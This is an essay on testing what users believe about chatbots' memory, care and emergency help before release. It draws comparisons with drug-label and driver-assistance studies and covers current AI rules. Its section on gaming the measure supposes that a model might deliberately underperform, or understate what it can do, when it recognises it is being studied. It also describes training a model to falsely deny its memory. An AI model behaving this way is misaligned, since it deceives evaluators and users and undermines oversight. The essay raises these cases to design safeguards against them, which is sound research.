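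Random assignment makes this good evidence that the names affected the answers, though it can't separate the effect of the word "Autopilot" from the effect of what people had already heard about Tesla. Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent the views of Tesla owners. That is a fair objection to using the 48% to estimate what owners believe, but a weaker one to the comparison between names, which shows what a name suggests to people who haven't used the system.

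The survey also shows why the direction of an error matters. Cadillac's Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions, according to Digital Trends, but InsideEVs reports that only 27% of people thought this was safe. Tesla's manual, by contrast, described Autopilot as a hands-on feature. Many people therefore overestimated Autopilot on this question, while most underestimated Super Cruise, at least on the roads where Cadillac allows hands-off driving.

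Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, penalises misleading names for driver-assistance systems. Its assessors judge what the company's materials imply and don't survey drivers. The *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) awards 10 points for a name that includes "assist" or a variant and 5 for a neutral name. It doesn't allow names containing "auto", "pilot" or anything else that implies more automation than the car has. Accurate marketing earns another 5 points, all of which are lost after a single violation. This method is more like an automated test of a chatbot's replies than a label study, because it scores the company's words as a proxy for what people believe.

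The penalty doesn't always affect the grade. Euro NCAP gives one score for how well the car assists the driver and another for how well it keeps the driver engaged. The points for the name are part of the engagement score, and only the lower of the two scores counts. A car that scores 80 for assistance and 95 for engagement could lose 10 points for its name and still be graded on the 80, because its engagement score would only fall to 85. If it had scored 80 for both, the same penalty would lower the score that counts to 70.

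In June 2025 Tesla's Model S scored 30% on this part of the assessment and 94% for its safety backup, for a grade of "Moderate" (Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025)). Euro NCAP said the name Autopilot and Tesla's promotional material lowered the score by suggesting full automation. But the name can't have been the main problem, because on the 2026 scale those two scores would add up to 124 out of 200, and full marks for name and marketing would raise the total to 139 at most, one point short of "Good". Euro NCAP also criticised the car for resisting drivers who tried to steer, and for switching the assistance off when they did.

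### Evidence that these tests make people safer

The FDA says that label-comprehension studies do not predict what people will do with a drug. Someone might answer every question about a naloxone label correctly and still panic when a friend stops breathing. The FDA tells companies not to ask participants what they would do themselves, and to run a separate study of actual use if they need to know how people will behave.

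For driver assistance, IIHS points to fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. These crashes show that driving hands-free with Autopilot is dangerous, but not that the drivers misunderstood the system or that a different name would have saved them. Tesla's manual already told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and IIHS's president said this message "clearly hasn't reached everybody".

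IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a later IIHS study of regular users of Autopilot, Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Many said they had needed to take over suddenly when the system did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been. The researchers concluded that cars need robust safeguards. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched itself off and would not restart, a lockout that can protect drivers regardless of what they believe about the system.

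Bad grades don't necessarily make a company change its marketing either. ETSC's *Euro NCAP launches ratings for advanced driver assistance systems* reports that Euro NCAP criticised Tesla's marketing as misleading when it published its first assisted-driving grades. Euro NCAP made much the same complaint in 2025. These grades are separate from its better-known star ratings. Since 2026, a car can lose points towards its stars for doing badly on driver monitoring or on sharing control with the driver, but not for having a misleading name.

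These tests are therefore good at finding misunderstandings, but the claim that they prevent injuries is mostly an inference. That inference is more plausible for drug labels, because a company can rewrite a sentence that people misread and test it again before anyone takes the drug.

### How far the comparison holds

The correct reading of a drug label stays the same until someone changes the label, at which point the FDA may require another study. If the label says to call 911 immediately, anyone who would wait has misread it. A chatbot's developer can change how it behaves overnight without changing how it looks, so the right answer to a question about its behavior can change too. The right answer can also differ between two people using the same product on the same day, if one of them has switched off its memory.

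The naloxone label covers one emergency, and eight messages were enough for it. People use chatbots for many purposes, including recipes, spreadsheets and grief, so nobody could test every belief a user might form. The FDA's approach of testing only the messages that matter most for safety is a partial solution. A developer could likewise test the few beliefs that matter most for safety, such as whether the chatbot will alert anyone in an emergency. These beliefs are also the most likely to have a definite right answer.

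A harder problem is that people learn about a chatbot by talking to it, perhaps for months, whereas they learn about a drug from its label, which a researcher can hand them in a shopping centre. A chatbot study modelled on the FDA's single interview would miss beliefs that take weeks to form, as some did in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

Driver assistance is a better comparison in some ways. Drivers also form beliefs about a machine's abilities by using it, and the machine can change after they buy it because companies such as Tesla update their cars' software remotely. But the most important question about all these systems is whether the driver has to keep watching the road, and in 2019 drivers had to do so with all five systems that IIHS asked about. No single question is as important for everyone who uses a chatbot.

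### AI rules in December 2026

**The European Union.** Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. Other parts of the Act require tests of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models, but Article 50 doesn't require companies to find out what users believe.

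California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has a similar condition. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. This depends on what people believe, so an operator could test it with a survey. But Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not say how to apply the test, and suggests that companies may want to make the disclosure anyway, given the risk of being sued. For most companies the disclosure will be cheaper than a survey, so the law gives them little reason to learn what their users think.

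An operator that knows a user is a minor must always make the disclosure. It must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, according to the text in LegiScan's *CA SB243*. A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of the bill that would have required reminders for all users, at the start of every conversation and every three hours after that.

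SB 243 also requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to publish its details. The procedure must include referring these users to a crisis service. Each year, operators report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on these procedures and the number of referrals they made (Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). That number measures how often the chatbot suggested help, but not whether users had expected it to do more.

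**China.** The most detailed rules are China's interim measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, sets out several duties that bear on users' beliefs:

- Providers have to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI and not a person.
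- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider has to remind them, with a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that an AI is producing the replies.
- Anyone who uses the service continuously gets a reminder about the time after every two hours.
- Users have to be able to copy and delete their chat history.
- If a user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as attempting suicide, the provider has to intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

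The last of these makes the product do what some users already expect, whereas most proposals for dealing with overattribution try to lower users' expectations. A user in China who thinks her companion chatbot would alert someone if she were in danger should now be right, provided the company obeys the rules and its software recognises the danger.

The measures also require a safety assessment when a provider launches a service, adds human-like features, or reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provider sends the assessment report to the provincial internet regulator. The report must cover, among other things, how the service handles emergencies, how many people use it and for how long, their ages, and complaints. None of the specific items covers what users believe, but a regulator could ask about that under the list's final category, which is for anything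 else that deserves attention.

The measures don't apply to work assistants, customer service or question-answering tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction, so they don't protect a user who trusts too many of a chatbot's factual answers. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan, about US$30,000 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). For a large company, the regulator's power to suspend the service is probably a stronger deterrent.

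In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's developer, to provide information about their chatbots, with a focus on children and teenagers. Such orders let the agency study an industry without pursuing a particular legal case (Lennett 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The FTC asked how the companies measure and test for negative effects before and after release, and how they use disclosures and advertising to inform users and parents about what the chatbots can do (Loeb & Loeb, *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*). A company could have included the results of any survey of its users' beliefs, but the orders don't require companies to run one.

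| Rule | Disclosure | Test of the system | Measurement of users' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless it is obvious | Not in this article | No |
| California, SB 243 | Yes, if a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | No, but requires a procedure for suicidal users | No |
| China's interim measures | Yes, with extra reminders | Yes, a safety assessment | No |
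| FTC inquiry | Asks what companies disclose | Asks how they test | No |

### Do reminders work?

These disclosures correct one belief, that the user is talking to a person. They are useful against fraud and for people who can't tell. But most of the mistakes researchers have found come from people who already know they are talking to an AI. Most participants in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' ten-country study knew this and still rated the chatbot as conscious. Chen and colleagues' video about how language models work didn't detectably correct such beliefs, and a pop-up contains much less information.

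The reminders are also oddly timed. They appear after two or three hours of continuous use, but the conversations that changed people's beliefs in Kirk and colleagues' trial lasted ten minutes at most.

The evidence on whether reminders cause harm is indirect. Rubin and colleagues' label experiments suggest that a reminder could take away some of the comfort, while Raveendhran and Foulk's suggest that it might help someone who is afraid of being judged. But neither team tested a reminder that interrupts a conversation with someone who already knows she is talking to a chatbot. A lonely user who has just described a terrible day could find a pop-up saying that nobody is there much more upsetting than a label she read before she started, and an experiment on first impressions wouldn't detect that.

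More specific information may work better, though the evidence from cars is mixed. In a second IIHS study, 80 people watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes and said what its assistance systems were doing. Half were first given a short explanation of the dashboard icons. The explanation helped people notice when the car had stopped steering, but many still couldn't say why. Most people in both groups also had trouble understanding what was happening when a vehicle ahead was too far away for the car to detect.

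A general reminder such as "You are talking to an AI" doesn't tell users whether anyone will be contacted for them in an emergency. Ana, the invented user, thinks her chatbot would probably alert someone if she were in danger. California's law requires the chatbot to refer her to a crisis service, but she would have to make the call herself. China's measures require the company to contact someone for her.

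## The case for and against measuring before release

None of these rules makes a company find out whether Ana knows that she might have to make the call herself. A developer could find out by asking people like her before releasing a product. The argument that developers should do this, and publish the results, has five premises:

1. Researchers can measure what users believe about an AI and how wrong they are.
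2. Developers' choices change what users believe.
3. Mistaken beliefs contribute to harm.
4. What people believe in a test before release predicts what users believe afterwards.
5. Publishing the results makes developers behave better.

Some of these have much better support than others:

| Premise | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs are measurable | Strong for memory and accuracy, weak for care | Researchers can check answers and saved notes, but not whether a chatbot has feelings |
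| Developers change them | Strong | Randomised experiments on voice, visible thinking and friendliness |
| They contribute to harm | Modest | No trial has changed only a belief and then measured harm |
| Tests predict later beliefs | Weak | Some beliefs change only after weeks of use, and nobody has compared a test with a later release |
| Publication improves conduct | Weakest | Nobody has tried it for AI, and Euro NCAP had to repeat its complaint about Tesla's marketing |

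A developer that only wants to improve its own product can do without the premise about publication, but it still needs some reason to think that users' beliefs about the AI matter.

### Why supporters want people in the tests

Most safety tests score a model's reply to a single prompt. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, argue that such tests miss harms that build up over time, because each reply can be harmless even when the overall pattern is harmful. The tests also treat all users as alike, and they score the text instead of its effect. The paper proposes experiments with people, followed by cheaper automated tests for whatever the experiments show to be harmful. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) similarly proposes assessing misuse by measuring what harmful tasks a person can accomplish with an AI's help.

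In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) call for measuring overreliance to become central to research on language models. They used three language models to sort 1,339 reports from a public database of AI incidents. The yearly number of reports involving overreliance rose between 2015 and 2025, but AI use also grew, so the rise doesn't show that the typical user became more careless.

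They concede that evidence of harm is thin and that the known cases are often isolated, but say this is partly because researchers lack good ways to measure overreliance. That is a good reason to do the research, but it isn't evidence that the harm is large, since anyone could say the same about any unmeasured harm.

They also expect the problem to persist as AI improves, because people find it harder to spot mistakes when they are rare. This seems right, but the total harm could still fall. If a model's error rate dropped from 20% to 2%, and the share of errors that users catch dropped from a half to a tenth, uncaught errors would fall from 10% of answers to 1.8%.

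This argument is about behaviour, so it supports asking about beliefs only where they affect what people do. A developer worried about wrong answers could plant errors in a test product and see who catches them, one method that Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues suggest. Asking about beliefs is more useful when the behaviour is too rare or too dangerous to stage. For example, researchers can't ethically wait until participants are in danger to see whether they message a chatbot instead of phoning someone.

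Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial suggests that developers' usual feedback can mislead them, which is another reason to measure. In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. A developer that trains on first impressions will therefore make its models friendlier than users want in the long run, and friendliness also changes what users believe. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and scores for relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

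Correcting a product after release can also hurt people. Akbulut and colleagues point out that sudden changes can distress users who have come to see an AI as a companion, as happened with Replika. They recommend testing human-like features in a controlled setting.

### Suleyman's alternative

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, would rather prevent the belief that AIs are conscious than measure it. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he warns about "seemingly conscious AI", a system that convincingly imitates consciousness without having it. He thinks developers could build one within a few years by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims of experience and the ability to set goals. People who believed it could suffer would then campaign for its rights, whether or not the belief was true. He wants companies to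 stop encouraging the idea that AIs are conscious and to build in "moments of disruption" that remind users of a system's limits, perhaps as a legal requirement.

The experiments support Suleyman's assumption that design affects such beliefs. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) adds a reason to expect mistakes: people's impressions depend on a system's human-like signals, while scientific assessments depend on its architecture. Developers can strengthen the signals without changing anything relevant to a theory of consciousness. Suleyman's evidence of harm is weaker, consisting mostly of reports of distressed or deluded users and a prediction about politics.

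He doesn't propose measuring users' beliefs, but his remedy requires it, because a moment of disruption might not correct the mistaken ones. Chen and colleagues' explanatory video didn't detectably correct them. Many of the features he lists, such as a long memory, also make a product more useful, as he acknowledges. Measuring specific beliefs would let a developer keep the memory and correct only the mistaken beliefs that come with it.

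### Objections

There is no agreed standard for judging how much an AI cares, but a developer can still test what users expect a chatbot to do for them. The developer can also report users' beliefs about the chatbot's feelings without calling them overestimates or underestimates. *AI and Consciousness* defends research on perceived consciousness as timely and tractable, even though what people perceive doesn't determine whether a system has experiences.

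Counting every belief in AI consciousness as an error would assume an answer that developers dispute. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, states that AIs are not conscious and criticises Anthropic for training Claude on a document that calls the question deeply uncertain. But Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reports that Suleyman would consider giving AI models rights if he saw evidence that they were conscious.

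**Answers differ between cultures.** If people in one country tend to choose high numbers, that should affect their ratings of a new system and its predecessor about equally, so comparing the two within that country removes much of the problem. But a result from Germany may not hold in Indonesia, so a developer would need to sample each country separately or say which countries it had left out.

**Beliefs change after months of use**, though some seem to settle sooner. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people had formed a view of the AI as more of a tool or more of a friend by the end of the first week, and that view then stayed fairly stable. But their beliefs about whether AI really is conscious changed only after repeated conversations.

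In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Replika and Character.AI users talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants' views of it began to converge on their views of their own companions. A few sessions with experienced users might therefore reveal beliefs that newcomers would take months to form. But participants' views of their own companions strongly predicted their views of the new chatbot, so they may have been applying old beliefs to it. Only 84 of the 110 people who began the trial completed the fourth week, and those who left may have felt differently. A developer would still have to check the results against real users after release.

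**The measure neglects underestimation.** *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that believing too readily in AI consciousness could cause mass confusion, while dismissing it could mean overlooking large-scale suffering. Underestimating ordinary abilities is harmful too. A question that asks for a probability picks up errors in both directions, so recording both takes no extra work. If a developer scored only overestimates, its measure would also be very easy to cheat.

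### How a developer could game the measure

Suppose a chatbot with stored memory takes account of a user's allergy in 80% of test conversations, and every user thinks the chance is 85%. The developer then trains the model to say that it can't remember earlier conversations. The memory feature works as before, but users now think the chance is 40%.

| | Before | After training the model to deny it |
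|---|---|---|
| Users' belief | 85% | 40% |
| Observed rate | 80% | 80% |
| Signed gap | +5 points | −40 points |
| Score that counts only overestimates | 5 | 0 |
| Size of the error | 5 points | 40 points |

The score is now perfect even though users' error is eight times as large. Someone who believes the denial may type a secret that the product then saves. The developer has also taught the model to say something false. The harm-weighted sum of positive gaps has this weakness unless the developer also reports a sum for the negative gaps.

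Denials of feelings are harder to assess. Akbulut and colleagues note that developers already train most general-purpose chatbots to deny being sentient. A true denial may correct a user's mistake, but if nobody knows whether it is true, a flat denial may make users more certain than the evidence allows. Suleyman argues that Claude's uncertainty about its own moral status isn't evidence of anything, because Anthropic trained it to express that uncertainty. The same argument applies to a model trained to deny having feelings. If fewer users believe that such a model is conscious, the denial has persuaded them, but they don't necessarily know more about AI. A developer shouldn't get credit for making users either more or less likely to believe that a model is conscious.

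A developer can also get a better result without retraining the model. It could test memory only with sentences such as "Remember that I'm allergic to nuts", which the product is more likely to save than a passing mention. This would raise the observed rate and shrink the gap. It could end the study after ten minutes, before participants form beliefs that take longer to develop. Or it could show participants a tutorial that ordinary users never see.

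The model might also behave differently during a study, even if nobody at the company intended it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that models can deliberately underperform in public evaluations to hide what they can do. A model that recognised that it was in a study of users' beliefs might likewise claim to understand, remember and care less than it would claim after release.

Several precautions would help:

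- **Penalise errors in both directions.** The squared error (b − s)² rises from 0.0025 to 0.16 in the allergy example, so the false denial makes the score 64 times worse.
- **Ask about things the product can do as well as things it can't.** A blanket denial lowers every estimate, but it doesn't help users tell the two apart.
- **Let outsiders choose some of the questions and test conversations** once the developer has finished the model.
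- **Repeat the questions with real users after release.** This would show whether a special tutorial or a short session had flattered the product.

Some ways of improving the score are welcome. A developer could make the memory more reliable, or show the tutorial to everyone. The developer could also let users name an emergency contact for the product to alert, which would make Ana's belief true.

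### A study a developer could run

The study would compare a new system with the one people use now:

1. Choose about five behaviours for which a mistaken belief could do harm, such as recalling an allergy, deleting a closed chat or alerting someone in an emergency. Write the questions and the analysis plan before collecting any data.
2. Recruit a sample that represents adults in the country, and a second sample of people who use chatbots heavily, including companion chatbots.
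3. Ask everyone to predict how many times out of 100 the product will do each of these things.
4. Randomly assign each person to the new system or the current one, in the real app with its memory feature and safeguards.
5. Repeat the questions after the first session, after a week and after four weeks.
6. Have testers measure how often each system does each thing, using several hundred test conversations per behaviour.
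7. Put the same questions to random samples of real users one month and six months after release, and repeat the test conversations in case the product has changed.

The question about emergencies needs different treatment, because it would be wrong to learn that someone expects a chatbot to call for help and then leave her believing it for four weeks. Researchers should ask each person this question only once, after she has used the product, and then immediately tell her what the product really does. Random assignment still lets them compare the two systems, but they need new participants for each later round.

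The new and current systems may differ in ability as well as in presentation, so the observed rates no longer cancel out:

g_new − g_current = (b_new − b_current) − (s_new − s_current)

If the new system recalls allergies 80% of the time instead of 60%, and users' estimates rise from 70% to 95%, the gap between estimate and performance grows from 10 points to 15. But better recall justified 20 of the 25 points by which users' estimates rose.

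**Sample size.** Chen and colleagues planned for at least 90 people per group, which gave them a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Two releases of the same product will probably differ by less. If users' estimates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a difference of 0.5 is 15 points and a difference of 0.2 is 6 points. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

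n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (0.955 × d²)

Here *d* is the difference measured in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 1.28 comes from the 90% chance of detection. Chen and colleagues planned for the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages, and the 0.955 adjusts for that test.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Two systems, one sample | Two systems, two samples |
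|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 90 | 180 | 360 |
| 0.2 | About 550 | 1,100 | 2,200 |

Detecting a difference two and a half times smaller takes about six times as many people. Testing five beliefs instead of one also makes a false alarm more likely. Using a 1% significance level for each belief would correct for this, but would raise the number of people needed to about 780 per group. If people's answers before using the system have a correlation of 0.6 with their later answers, adjusting for the earlier answers would reduce that number to about 64% of its size, or roughly 500 per group.

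**Cost and delay.** *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a study that paid people $16.50 each to answer questions before and after reading about AI. At that rate, one session with 2,200 people would cost $36,300. To finish a four-week trial with that many people, a developer would need to recruit about 2,470, since 11% of participants dropped out of Kirk and colleagues' trial. Paying them all for 21 sessions of 15 minutes, at the $15 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, would cost about $195,000. Staff and test conversations would add to this. A company that trains leading models could afford the total, but a small one that builds a companion app perhaps could not.

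The delay is a more serious objection. Anthropic's September releases were three weeks apart, so a four-week trial of the first would still have been running when the second came out. A developer could finish the single session before release, start the longer trial at the same time, and publish the trial's results when they are ready. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes, which the researchers describe as typical for studies of first impressions. A session of that length would catch misunderstandings that people already have or form quickly, but miss those that develop more slowly.

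### What to publish, and three uses for the results

A useful report would give the model version, the date, the countries, the exact questions, and how many people took part and dropped out. For each behaviour, it would give the average belief and the observed rate separately, along with the shares of users whose estimates were more than 20 points too high and more than 20 points too low. It would show results for heavy users separately and list what the developer changed as a result of the test. The follow-up results should appear in the same place, so readers can see how well the first test predicted them.

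A developer could use the results for internal diagnosis, public reporting or a release threshold.

| Use | What has to be true | Main danger | Is the evidence good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal diagnosis | Beliefs are measurable, design changes them, and the chosen ones matter | The company ignores an awkward result | Yes |
| Public reporting | Publication also improves conduct, or at least informs outsiders | The company designs the study to look good | Enough for a trial |
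| Release threshold | The belief also leads to serious harm, and the test predicts it after release | Strong pressure to game the test, and delays to useful products | Only for a few beliefs |

Measuring before release is easiest to justify as an internal diagnosis. If a developer learns that many users expect the chatbot to alert someone, it can correct that belief without knowing exactly how many injuries the belief would have caused. Developers also have less reason to manipulate a score that nobody outside the company sees. But a company under commercial pressure could keep a bad result to itself and release the product anyway.

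Publication would make that harder, but it isn't clear how much difference it would make. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, say researchers can't see well enough how AI companies and governments use evaluation results in their decisions. The only way to learn whether publishing helps is for some companies to do it. Outsiders could then check whether the companies with the largest gaps fixed them, and whether those gaps predicted complaints or injuries.

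A release threshold needs the most evidence, because it could keep a useful product from people. It would be a mistake to set one for "seems conscious" or "understands me". What users expect a chatbot to do in an emergency is a better candidate, because the correct answer is clear and a mistake could kill someone. For a chatbot that can't contact anyone, a developer might require that no more than 10% of users think there's more than a 20% chance it would alert someone. If the developer allowed for sampling error as the FDA does with drug labels, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval would have to be below 10%. In a test of 550 people, the product would pass if at most 42 believed this.

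A product that failed wouldn't necessarily need retraining. The developer could change the chatbot so that whenever a user writes that she is in danger, it tells her it can't contact anyone for her and gives her a number to call. The developer could then test the new version on another 550 people within days.
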